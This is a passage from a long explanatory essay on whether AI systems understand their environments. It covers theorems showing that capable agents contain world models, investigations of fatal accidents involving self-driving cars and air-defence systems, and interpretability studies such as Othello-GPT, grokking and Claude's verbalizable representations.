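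The theorem is most informative about systems that lack a causal model. A program without the right causal information must do badly under some shift, however well it has done so far. For the pneumonia program, that shift would be a change in who receives intensive care. It is much harder to use the theorem to show that a system has a causal model, because one would have to know that the system performs well under interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones. Good results in a dozen hospitals are far from enough to show that. Richens and Everitt expect that a system robust to fewer shifts would still have a causal model, but a less complete one.

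The 2024 theorem also covers only decisions that do not affect the environment on which the score depends. It applies to reserving a bed, which does not change the patient's condition, but not to sending someone home or firing a gun. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents whose actions change their surroundings, including every machine whose actions kill or save people.

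### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what an agent must have learned if it can pursue many goals in one environment. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P. These probabilities never change, the agent always sees the true state, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.

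The agent receives a goal and chooses actions without randomising. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. A sub-goal might be to reach a certain state at the next step or eventually. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The failure rate δ sets how far the agent may fall short of the best possible strategy. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable chance. If the best strategy succeeds 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

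By their Theorem 1, anyone who knows what such an agent would do for each goal can compute an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a machine manages a ward, and a researcher wants to know how likely a certain kind of patient is to return within a week after the machine sends them home. She gives it the goal of pressing one of two buttons and then sending home fifty such patients, one after another. It succeeds if it pressed the left button and at most k of them return, or if it pressed the right button and more than k return. She only needs to know which button it would press for each k, so the machine doesn't have to send any patients home.

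If the true probability is 0.3, about 15 of the 50 will return. At k = 14 the right button has the better chance, about 55 per cent, and at k = 15 the left button does, with about 57 per cent. An optimal agent switches at 15, and 15/50 equals the true probability of 0.3. In general, the agent switches at the median number of returns, which is within one of the average.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but not by much, because it can choose the worse bet only if that bet's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the better bet's. With N tries, a standard inequality on how far a random count differs from its average then shows that the switch falls within √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of NP. Dividing this distance by N gives the maximum error in the estimate. Each try uses two sub-goals and the button adds one, so n = 2N + 1, and substituting (n − 1)/2 for N gives the theorem's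 bound.

The error shrinks as the goals get deeper, even if the agent often fails. An agent with δ = 0.9 needs to succeed only a tenth as often as the best strategy, but if it can do this at depth 1,001, the error for P = 0.5 is at most about 0.07. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot gain general long-range competence without learning how its environment works, however it is trained.

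They also tested the idea on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely on some goals at every goal depth. They trained these agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Although the theorem guarantees nothing about such agents, a simplified version of the method recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, though an environment with 20 states is very small.

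### A fatal outcome that the bound does not notice

Suppose that an agent's failure rate is 0.1 for all goals up to depth 101, which corresponds to fifty tries. The error bound then depends only on P:

| True probability P | Largest possible error | Error as a multiple of P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.0047 | 4.7 |

As an outcome gets rarer, the absolute error in the estimates shrinks, but the error relative to P grows much larger. If one in a thousand patients of a certain kind dies after the machine sends them home, the theorem allows any estimate from zero to almost six in a thousand, so it doesn't rule out an agent that treats the death as impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not need to learn some improbable transitions.

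The bets themselves also contribute to this limitation. With fifty patients and a risk of 0.001, the chance that nobody dies is about 95 per cent, so a perfect agent and an agent that believed death was impossible would both bet on "no deaths" every time. Their choices would begin to differ only at about 693 patients, where at least one death becomes more likely than not. With δ = 0.1, the second agent could keep betting on "no deaths" up to about 750 patients, or a goal depth of about 1,500, and still meet the required standard.

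Richens and colleagues measure competence by how often the agent reaches its goals, so an outcome that spoils one attempt in a thousand hardly affects the figure, however serious it is. A hospital would also weigh severity. If a free bed is worth 1 point and a death loses 10,000, a 0.001 risk of death after discharge is an expected loss of 10 points, which is more than the bed is worth, so the patient should stay. An agent that treats the risk as zero would send such patients home, and 999 in 1,000 would survive. Rare events are also hard to test for before deployment, partly because they change the success rate so little.

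Their Theorem 2 concerns agents whose goals extend only to the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal for every goal of this kind, its choices put no limits on the transition probabilities, because it only has to pick the best action, not estimate how good that action is. It would choose the same action whether the two options had chances of success of 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.002 and 0.001. The agent may still have a world model, but its performance is no evidence of one. This is relevant to machines that make one decision at a time, such as the classifier at the checkpoint, whose designers might judge it only by whether each decision to fire was correct.

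### Agents that randomise or cannot see everything

Many real agents choose partly at random, and hardly any see the whole state of their surroundings. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the 2025 theorem to both cases. An agent that presses each button half the time wins at least half as often as the best strategy, yet its choices reveal nothing. His result therefore requires a failure rate below one half. It also has a looser bound. With N tries the error is at most

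√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = log( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) )

For fifty tries and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 0.12 when P = 0.5 and 0.037 when P = 0.001. The last two terms do not shrink as P does, so an agent that randomises can be even more wrong about a rare death. Cifuentes also found a much simpler set of bets for agents that do not randomise, such as one success against a long run of failures. Even with a perfect agent, his method would estimate a probability of 0.001 as zero until the run of failures exceeded about 6,900.

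The extension to partial observability is harder to interpret. Cifuentes proves that the bound still holds if the agent gets only incomplete observations, or even the same observation in every state. An agent that always sees the same thing can't tell where it is, but it can still reach its goals because they refer to the true states. An optimal strategy is to press the right button and then move at random, because there is no time limit and a random walk eventually reaches every state. The agent has to know in advance which bet is better, but it doesn't have to detect that it has reached a goal. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the result false.

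He also notes that the agent may need no world model if the goals refer only to observations. If every state looks the same, for instance, the best strategy does not depend on the transition probabilities. Something similar can arise in practice, because engineers usually have to score a machine by what instruments record. If they count a success whenever a target disappears from the radar screen, the weapon does not need to learn whether it destroyed the target or the target flew behind a hill.

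*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaced the requirement that an agent do well on every goal with a requirement on its average performance. This is more realistic, and it explains why the experiment succeeded with agents that failed on some goals. But the guarantee then also applies only on average. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 combinations of state and action, each with 20 possible next states. With an average error of 0.01, the predictions could be completely wrong for ten of those combinations and perfect for the rest, and the ten could be the dangerous ones.

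Nayebi doesn't claim that one can recover the transition probabilities when an agent cannot see everything. Different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, so an agent may perform well without distinguishing them. But to perform well, it does need a kind of memory. It has to keep apart past experiences that call for clearly different predictions about the future, at least where its tasks depend on the difference.

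Nayebi also relates these results to Pearl's levels. If choosing an action amounts to an intervention, an agent's choices approximately reveal P(next state | state, do(action)). They generally do not reveal counterfactuals, for the same reason that a perfect trial could not settle whether the woman who died at home would have lived in hospital. The exception is an environment without chance, where each action has exactly one result. The choices also do not reveal every causal link between simultaneous variables. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can pursue any goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two such variables influences the other, but adapting to a changed environment can require this knowledge. So a machine might handle every task at one hospital and still fail at another.

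### From the theorems to real machines

Real environments break most of the assumptions. Sensors miss things, and the probabilities change when an enemy adapts or a hospital hires new staff. The requirement that every state be reachable from every other is especially hard to meet, because no sequence of actions leads back from a patient's death. One way around this is to describe the ward instead of the patient, so that a similar patient takes the empty place. The theorem then applies to the rate at which patients die, but the description omits the fact that each death is final. The conclusions may still hold for real machines, but the proofs do not cover them.

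Applying the theorems would also require showing that an agent is as competent as they assume, and few people could test a deployed system on goals a hundred steps deep. An agent that failed such a test might still have a good world model but plan badly with it. The method requires only the agent's choices, not access to its parameters, so an outsider could in principle use it on a commercial product. Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract world models in this way to check the safety of an agent's plans, though an estimate of zero may only mean that an event is rare.

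Even when all the conditions hold, an agent "contains" a world model only in the sense that the information is present in its choices. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that the theorems do not show whether the agent uses that information to plan. A version of Block's look-up machine, with a stored action for every goal and situation, would satisfy Theorem 1 as well as any planner. Nobody could build that machine either, but the proofs use far fewer bets than there are possible goals, and a modest table could cover them. Such a table would contain a world model, but a machine using it could not work out anything about a case the table did not list.

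Like the hired killer, an agent with an accurate world model may be indifferent to the deaths it predicts. The proof of Theorem 1 depends on such indifference. If the outcome is a patient's death, the agent must be as willing to pursue "more than k deaths" as "at most k deaths", whichever is easier to achieve. An agent that refused to aim at more deaths would press the left button every time. A researcher would estimate from its choices that the probability of death was zero, and would get the same estimate for an agent that had never learned that the patient could die.

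## What did sensor-driven systems miss in fatal and near-fatal accidents?

The theorems are based on what an agent would choose across many goals. Accident investigators have only one bad outcome to study, but they often have logs of what the machine computed beforehand. With these they can distinguish what the sensors detected from how the software, or the people reading its display, interpreted it.

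### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the software computed in the last seconds before the crash.

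The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted the object's path from the usual goal for that class and the object's tracking history (its earlier positions). For example, the software assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along the lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" and treated it as standing still.

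| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
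| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision ahead |

Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions and treated her as an object that had just appeared. When a classification lasted long enough for her movement to count, the software combined that movement with the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the lane beside the car. Before the last 1.2 seconds, it never predicted that she would end up fully in front of the car.

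The software had a category for pedestrians, but it assigned no goal to those who were not near a crossing. By the NTSB's own description, it could still predict from a person's speed that they would cross in the middle of a block, so the agency's conclusion that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" is slightly too strong. But the software could make this prediction only for someone it had continually classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

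The car did not need to classify her correctly to avoid her. The sensors tracked her until the crash, and a program that connected her successive positions, without identifying the object, would probably have shown something moving steadily into the car's lane. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within the limits its engineers had set for automatic braking. It was still about 48 metres away when the lidar first classified her as a bicycle.

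By the time the software predicted a collision, those limits were too low to prevent it. The engineers had also added a one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the delay, the software suppressed emergency braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the crash, not if it could only make it less severe. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the car reached Herzberg. The operator had been looking down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds, and she took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 39 miles per hour.

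Volvo had equipped the car with emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how Herzberg walked. Volvo's braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, according to Smart Cities Dive. Luu's notes on the company's inquiry recount that it stopped, then drove off again with her underneath and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

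The technical account comes from Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, and deserves some caution. The law firm in charge of the wider inquiry represented both Cruise and General Motors (Smith, 2024), and the published version of Exponent's analysis is partly redacted (Koopman, 2024).

According to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the software had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before the first collision. After the taxi hit her, the software classified the event as a side impact and so responded by pulling over to the outermost lane, when the situation called for an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists the errors behind this: the system failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the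 car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position.

Pulling out of traffic is sensible after a scrape along the door. Here it was disastrous because the woman was under the car, and the software had no representation of that. A driver who had just seen someone land in front of the car and then felt a bump would suspect she was underneath, even without seeing her. Exponent reportedly concluded that a human driver would have done better. According to Fox Business, it also accepted that the taxi could not have predicted the first accident. The software had tracked the woman moments earlier, but it apparently did not use that information when deciding whether the car could safely move.

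### Patriot batteries, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies them. A crew watches the resulting symbols and can launch missiles at the objects.

On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when an air-defence battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at it. The radar had correctly detected a descending object, but the computer misidentified it. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad, because they covered types from all over the world, and that the Tornado met them as it began to descend. The aircraft also failed to answer the battery's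 electronic request for identification, most likely because a power fault had disabled its transponder. The battery could not send a second, unencrypted kind of request because it did not have the codes.

The symbol on the display omitted the most important fact about the descent, that the Tornado was coming in to land at a friendly airfield. The crew watching the display might have worked this out, but their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they had little information about the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

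Eleven days later, another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and notified a coordination centre. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the centre then also designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. The centre should have checked the battery's judgement, but it seems to have only repeated it.

Because the batteries also operated among far more friends than enemies, they could be right about nearly every aircraft and still be wrong in a large share of the cases in which someone acted on their output. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. The two mistaken engagements amounted to about one per 20,000 flights, but they made up two of the eleven times that US batteries fired, or 18 per cent.

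The Board described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and added that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, when there would be no time for anything else. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) is more critical, reporting that operational tests had already shown that the system could misclassify aircraft, but that this never reached the operators' training. Hawley, who worked at the Army Research Laboratory, also quotes a general's worry about the crews' "absolute trust in automation".

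Hawley uses a standard definition of situational awareness that includes perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. The Patriot crews perceived a symbol and largely left the computer to interpret it. The designers had expected operators to deal with whatever the computer could not, but had paid little attention to what that would be. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports from an Army briefing that twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened the officers' ability to follow other air traffic. So it is hard to say that the machine failed to understand something the crew would otherwise have understood, since by 2003 neither was in a good position to understand it.

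### Waymo and the school buses, 2025 to 2026

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading with its signals on. Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that, according to Texas officials, Waymo's driverless taxis broke this law at least 19 times between the start of the school year and the company's recall in December 2025. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, had opened an investigation in October. The recall updated the software of 3,067 vehicles.

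The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the later incidents, in Austin on 12 January. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Its software sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

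Here the software had apparently represented the possibility that mattered, but a person gave it the wrong answer. *School Bus Fleet*, a trade magazine, ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), but the NTSB had published only preliminary facts and had not determined a cause. It is also unclear why the system's design let one mistaken word send the car past extended stop arms. The person was asked only about the bus's signals. The law exists because a child may step into the road, but a car could follow it perfectly without any information about children.

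Six vehicles passed the bus that morning, and five of them were ordinary passenger cars driven by humans. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, has said he is confident that the company's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, and as of January none of the incidents had involved a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

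Public accounts of the recall describe a software update but do not explain what it changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo altered how its cars recognise stopped buses or how they respond to them. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman judges that the recall did not fully fix the problem. Talk1370, an Austin radio station, reported another illegal pass on 25 March 2026, which the NTSB added to its investigation. Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, so a finding on the cause may not come before 2027.

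### USS Vincennes, 1988

People were involved in operating all these machines, but even an attentive person might not have prevented the harm. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard (*Time*, 1988). The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's most advanced air-defence system. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) that the sensor data were accurate and that people still had to judge what type of aircraft had been detected.

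Flight 655 had taken off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by airliners and military aircraft. It climbed steadily within a civilian air corridor and transmitted a civilian identification code. But a member of the ship's crew also picked up a military code and attributed it to the airliner. Cox (2018), a director of the Navy's historical command, writes in the history *The Fog of War* that this code most likely came from an F-14 fighter on the ground at Bandar Abbas. A sailor looked for the airliner in the published schedule but missed it, partly because the control room was dark and the flight was late.

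The captain, William Rogers, then asked about the contact by its track number, 4474. The computer had meanwhile combined its track of the airliner with another ship's, renumbered it 4131, and given the number 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier. Rogers therefore heard that the contact was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. Crowe wrote in 1988 that investigators had not satisfactorily explained why the crew believed the airliner was descending, so Cox's account may be incomplete. Crowe also doubted that the altitude had settled the decision.

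Rogers and his crew knew what a missile does to an aircraft and why it would matter if the aircraft were full of passengers. They also knew that they were fighting Iranian gunboats, that F-14s had been flying from Bandar Abbas all week, and that intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. This made a fighter seem likely. When the airliner didn't answer radio warnings, which its pilots may never have heard, its silence looked like more evidence. Having an idea of what a real attack would look like had helped Petrov doubt an alarm, but it helped the crew of the *Vincennes* make sense of a false one.

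David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, had also been told that the contact was an F-14. He ordered his ship's missile radar to lock on to it, because a fighter would probably detect the beam and react. The aircraft didn't react, gave off no fighter radar signals and kept climbing, so Carlson correctly concluded that it was an airliner. In Pearl's terms, he had carried out an intervention, and he used what he knew about fighters to interpret the result. He told nobody on the *Vincennes*, because he assumed that Aegis gave its crew better information than he had.

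The display design also contributed. The crew had misread correct data that engineers could have made harder to misread. Crowe recommended that engineers look into having the large screen show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and he wanted further work to make the displays more useful for rapid decisions.

### Is "lack of understanding" an explanation?

An engineer could reasonably say that a machine's lack of understanding did not cause these accidents. The NTSB's report on Tempe and the Ministry of Defence's report on the Tornado list causes in detail, and neither includes it. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of Herzberg's death and linked several contributing factors to Uber's poor safety culture. People had decided to delay the braking, switch off Volvo's system and leave one operator alone with the car. Blaming the software for not understanding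 pedestrians could distract from these decisions.

The repairs were also specific. Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the classification changes and to brake hard even when braking can only make a crash less severe. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's estimate that the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber already knew the crash in detail when it made this estimate, but Volvo's factory braking, a simpler system that nobody would credit with much understanding, also did well in simulation. Uber's test fleet had already driven the same route about 50,000 times, so a lack of understanding that was present on every trip cannot explain why a car crashed on that night and not on the others.

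That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a missing ability can help explain an accident even if most trips don't require it. Someone who cannot swim may take the same ferry thousands of times, and the inability will still help explain why they drown when it sinks. In Tempe, the Uber software could not work out that something moving across the road will probably keep moving across it, whatever it is. An entry for pedestrians outside crossings would have covered Herzberg, but perhaps not somebody pushing a loaded shopping trolley. Engineers can add an entry for that too, but only after they have thought of it or someone has been hurt.

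The Cruise accident supports this view better than the Uber accident does. Cruise's software had the right categories, and engineers had given it an emergency stop, but it failed to connect its record of a woman in front of the car with the fact that the car had just hit something. A driver would know not to move when a pedestrian has disappeared near the bumper, because people do not vanish and a moving car drags what is caught beneath it. The software's failure could also be described as a missing rule, but a driver can work out that rule from this knowledge.

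The phrase helps explain Tempe and San Francisco if it means predictive understanding. In that sense it describes how general the fault was, which is compatible with poor design. Other kinds of understanding add little to the explanation, because a car with the same tracking software would have hit Herzberg whether or not it had them. The phrase explains less about the Tornado, because narrower criteria or working identification equipment would probably have saved the aircraft. The Austin incident of 12 January is poor evidence either way, because the remote worker gave the wrong answer. The *Vincennes* shows that people who understand consequences very well can still kill because they are wrong about what is in front of them.

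The two diagnoses also require different tests. If the fault in Tempe was only the discarded tracking history, investigators can rerun the crash with the new software and see whether the car stops. If the software lacked a more general ability to predict movement, they also need to try cases its engineers did not have in mind, such as a person on crutches or a child dragging a sledge. If the car avoids these without new rules, the narrower diagnosis was probably right.

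## How much do trained models understand, on the evidence so far?

In a laboratory, researchers can record a trained network's internal states, alter them and see how the output changes. They still have to say what would count as understanding, and two recent accounts are precise enough to test.

### Two accounts of what to look for

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) sets four conditions for a system to understand some property of a target, such as the position of a planet. The system must contain a model of the target. That model must track the property rather than merely memorise past cases. Stable links must connect the model to the target, as when a camera turns a scene into numbers and a fixed rule turns the highest score into a label. The system itself must also be able to derive roughly correct predictions from the model. Freeborn counts the links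 as part of the system, so any understanding belongs to the sensors, network and output rules together.

The condition about memorising is the hardest to check. One way is to change things that should make no difference, such as the lighting in a photograph, and see whether the prediction stays the same. Another is to ask whether the system has compressed its data. If D is the data and H is a rule, the rule compresses the data when

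L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L(D) is the number of bits it takes to list the data, L(H) the number it takes to state the rule, and L(D | H) the number it takes to add whatever the rule leaves out. Suppose the data are all the sums of two numbers from 0 to 112, with only the remainder after division by 113 as the answer. A list of the 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits, while a program that states the rule takes perhaps a few hundred and leaves nothing out. Compression is not sufficient, because a shortcut also compresses. A network that labels every vehicle on a dusty road "hostile" has found a very compact description of its training photographs.

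Freeborn deliberately leaves causes out of his definition, which makes it less demanding than predictive understanding. The program that learned from the pneumonia records could meet all four of his conditions and still send the asthma patients home.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat understanding something as grasping how its parts connect, and they distinguish three levels. A model has conceptual understanding if it uses a single internal representation for different descriptions of one thing. It understands the state of the world if it connects such representations into facts and updates them as things change. It has principled understanding if it replaces memorised facts with a compact procedure that generates them. They don't assign language models as a class to a level, because one model may use a general procedure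 for some tasks and crude word statistics for others.

### A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge

The best-known evidence for the conceptual level comes from work by Templeton and colleagues (2024) on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model. A feature is a direction in the space of numbers that represent text inside the model, and researchers can measure how strongly a given text activates it. One feature responded to text that named or described the Golden Gate Bridge, in English or another language, and to pictures of it. It responded most strongly only when the bridge was present and more weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks, so it was not a feature for bridges or landmarks in general.

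A state can correlate with something without being about it, as the fading of a curtain correlates with sunlight. Beckmann and Queloz therefore rely on an intervention by Templeton and colleagues, who forced a model's Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model normally said it had none, but during the intervention it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

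This proves that the feature can affect what the model writes. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally uses the feature, because no ordinary text activates the feature at ten times its maximum. A representation of the bridge should also explain why the model succeeds at tasks that involve the bridge, and making the model talk about the bridge in every conversation doesn't show that this feature does. Even a perfect feature of this kind, like an accurate classifier, would contain no information about consequences.

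### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can alter discs all over the board, so nobody can tell from the last move alone which moves are legal next.

Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network called Othello-GPT only to predict the next move from lists of Othello moves. They never gave it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves with very high accuracy, even when the researchers removed large parts of the tree of possible games from its training data. This makes it unlikely that the network relied on memorized games.

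To test whether it tracked the board, they used a probe, a small separate network trained to reconstruct information from the main network's internal states. The probe identified the contents of each square with an error rate of about 2 per cent. The same kind of probe failed on a network with random parameters, so the information came from training. Nanda later found that much simpler probes work if they classify the discs as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

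A probe can extract information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore altered the internal states until the probe indicated a different board, without changing the list of moves. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could produce that board. This is better evidence than the bridge feature, because the new output was correct for the altered board and not merely different. Freeborn concludes that the network understands the state of the board in his sense.

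Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, doubt that networks like this one have learned the board itself. They trained several kinds of network on Othello games, then briefly trained them on new tasks, each of which assigned every board position a 0 or a 1 at random. A network that represents the game as a series of boards should give the same answer to two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should often give different answers when the boards differ. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network behind Othello-GPT and most language models) scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, while an identical network without the training on Othello games scored 0.71. The score for distinguishing different boards was 0.62 with that training and 0.84 without it.

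The networks seemed to group together boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often put discs in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one. Its original task had required it only to get the legal moves right.

The two sets of results can be reconciled. If a probe identifies 98 per cent of the squares correctly and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 right only about 27 per cent of the time (0.98^64). A network can therefore use a mostly accurate representation of the board to choose its moves without having the complete board available for a new task. Similarly, a hospital system that learned to predict which alarms nurses would respond to might retain only the information about each patient that affects those responses.

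### From memorised sums to a rule

The clearest example of principled understanding also comes from remainders after division by 113. Freeborn repeated an experiment that Power and colleagues introduced in 2022 and Nanda and colleagues analysed a year later. He trained a small transformer on 60 per cent of the 12,769 sums and tested it on the rest. It soon answered nearly all the training sums correctly but did badly on the others, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After a long period of little apparent change, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent, which researchers call grokking.

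Freeborn also took the scores that the trained network gave each possible answer for every pair of numbers, and broke this table down into regular waves. A small, orderly set of waves accounted for most of the pattern, whereas a table of memorised answers would need many unrelated ones. This suggests that the scores depended on the sum of the two numbers. Nanda and colleagues had found that their network treated numbers as rotations. To add 110 and 5, one can turn a dial by 110/113 of a full circle and then by another 5/113. The dial passes its starting point and stops at 2/113, so the answer is 2.

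Freeborn trained the network with weight decay, a penalty that pushes the parameters towards small values and so favours simple solutions. Citing Power and colleagues, he reports that without this penalty the network goes on memorising indefinitely. Whether a network learns a rule can therefore depend on a technical training setting that has nothing to do with the subject matter.

It also helps that a short, exact rule exists, though large language models don't always find such a rule even in arithmetic. Freeborn cites Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who looked inside several models and found that they combined many rules of thumb, each of which worked for some numbers, rather than recalling sums or following the general method. The behaviour of a crowd in a burning building is unlikely to have a simpler description than addition.

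### Representations a model can put into words

The Othello and addition networks are small, and each does only one thing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reports on a much larger model, Claude. The researchers developed a technique for identifying the representations that a model is poised to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does so. They call these representations the J-space and found them in a band of the network's middle layers.

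Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the example of "France". Once this representation is active in the J-space, the model can use it to retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent. This is closer to how people use a concept than the bridge feature was, because many different operations take the same representation as input. The J-space also carries intermediate reasoning steps that the model does not write down.

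When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally, wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but Anthropic reports that it lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". So the J-space supports flexible reasoning, but most of what makes Claude's conversation impressive doesn't depend on it. A language model could write a good discharge letter for a patient without having used the J-space to consider what would happen to the patient at home.

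Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's research on its own product, Claude, though it has had some outside scrutiny. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on a model with public parameters. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache recount that they questioned a member of the Anthropic team while the work was in progress, and that the team revised its report partly in response. Their interest comes from their many years of work on a theory that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. A similar arrangement in Claude would establish felt understanding only if the theory were true and applied to machines. Hugging Face concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

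### Good orbits and a nonsensical law of gravity

Kepler could predict where a planet would be by fitting an ellipse to its path. Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. This law explains the ellipses and also applies to tides and falling apples. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

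They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It received the positions of the planets at regular intervals and had to predict the next ones. On systems that it had never seen, its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation in a quantity the predictions account for, and 1 is the maximum.)

They then trained the network a little further to report the strength of the force on each planet. A program searched for the formula that best fitted the network's answers in each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, velocities and positions, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time, so a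 model could pass the test.

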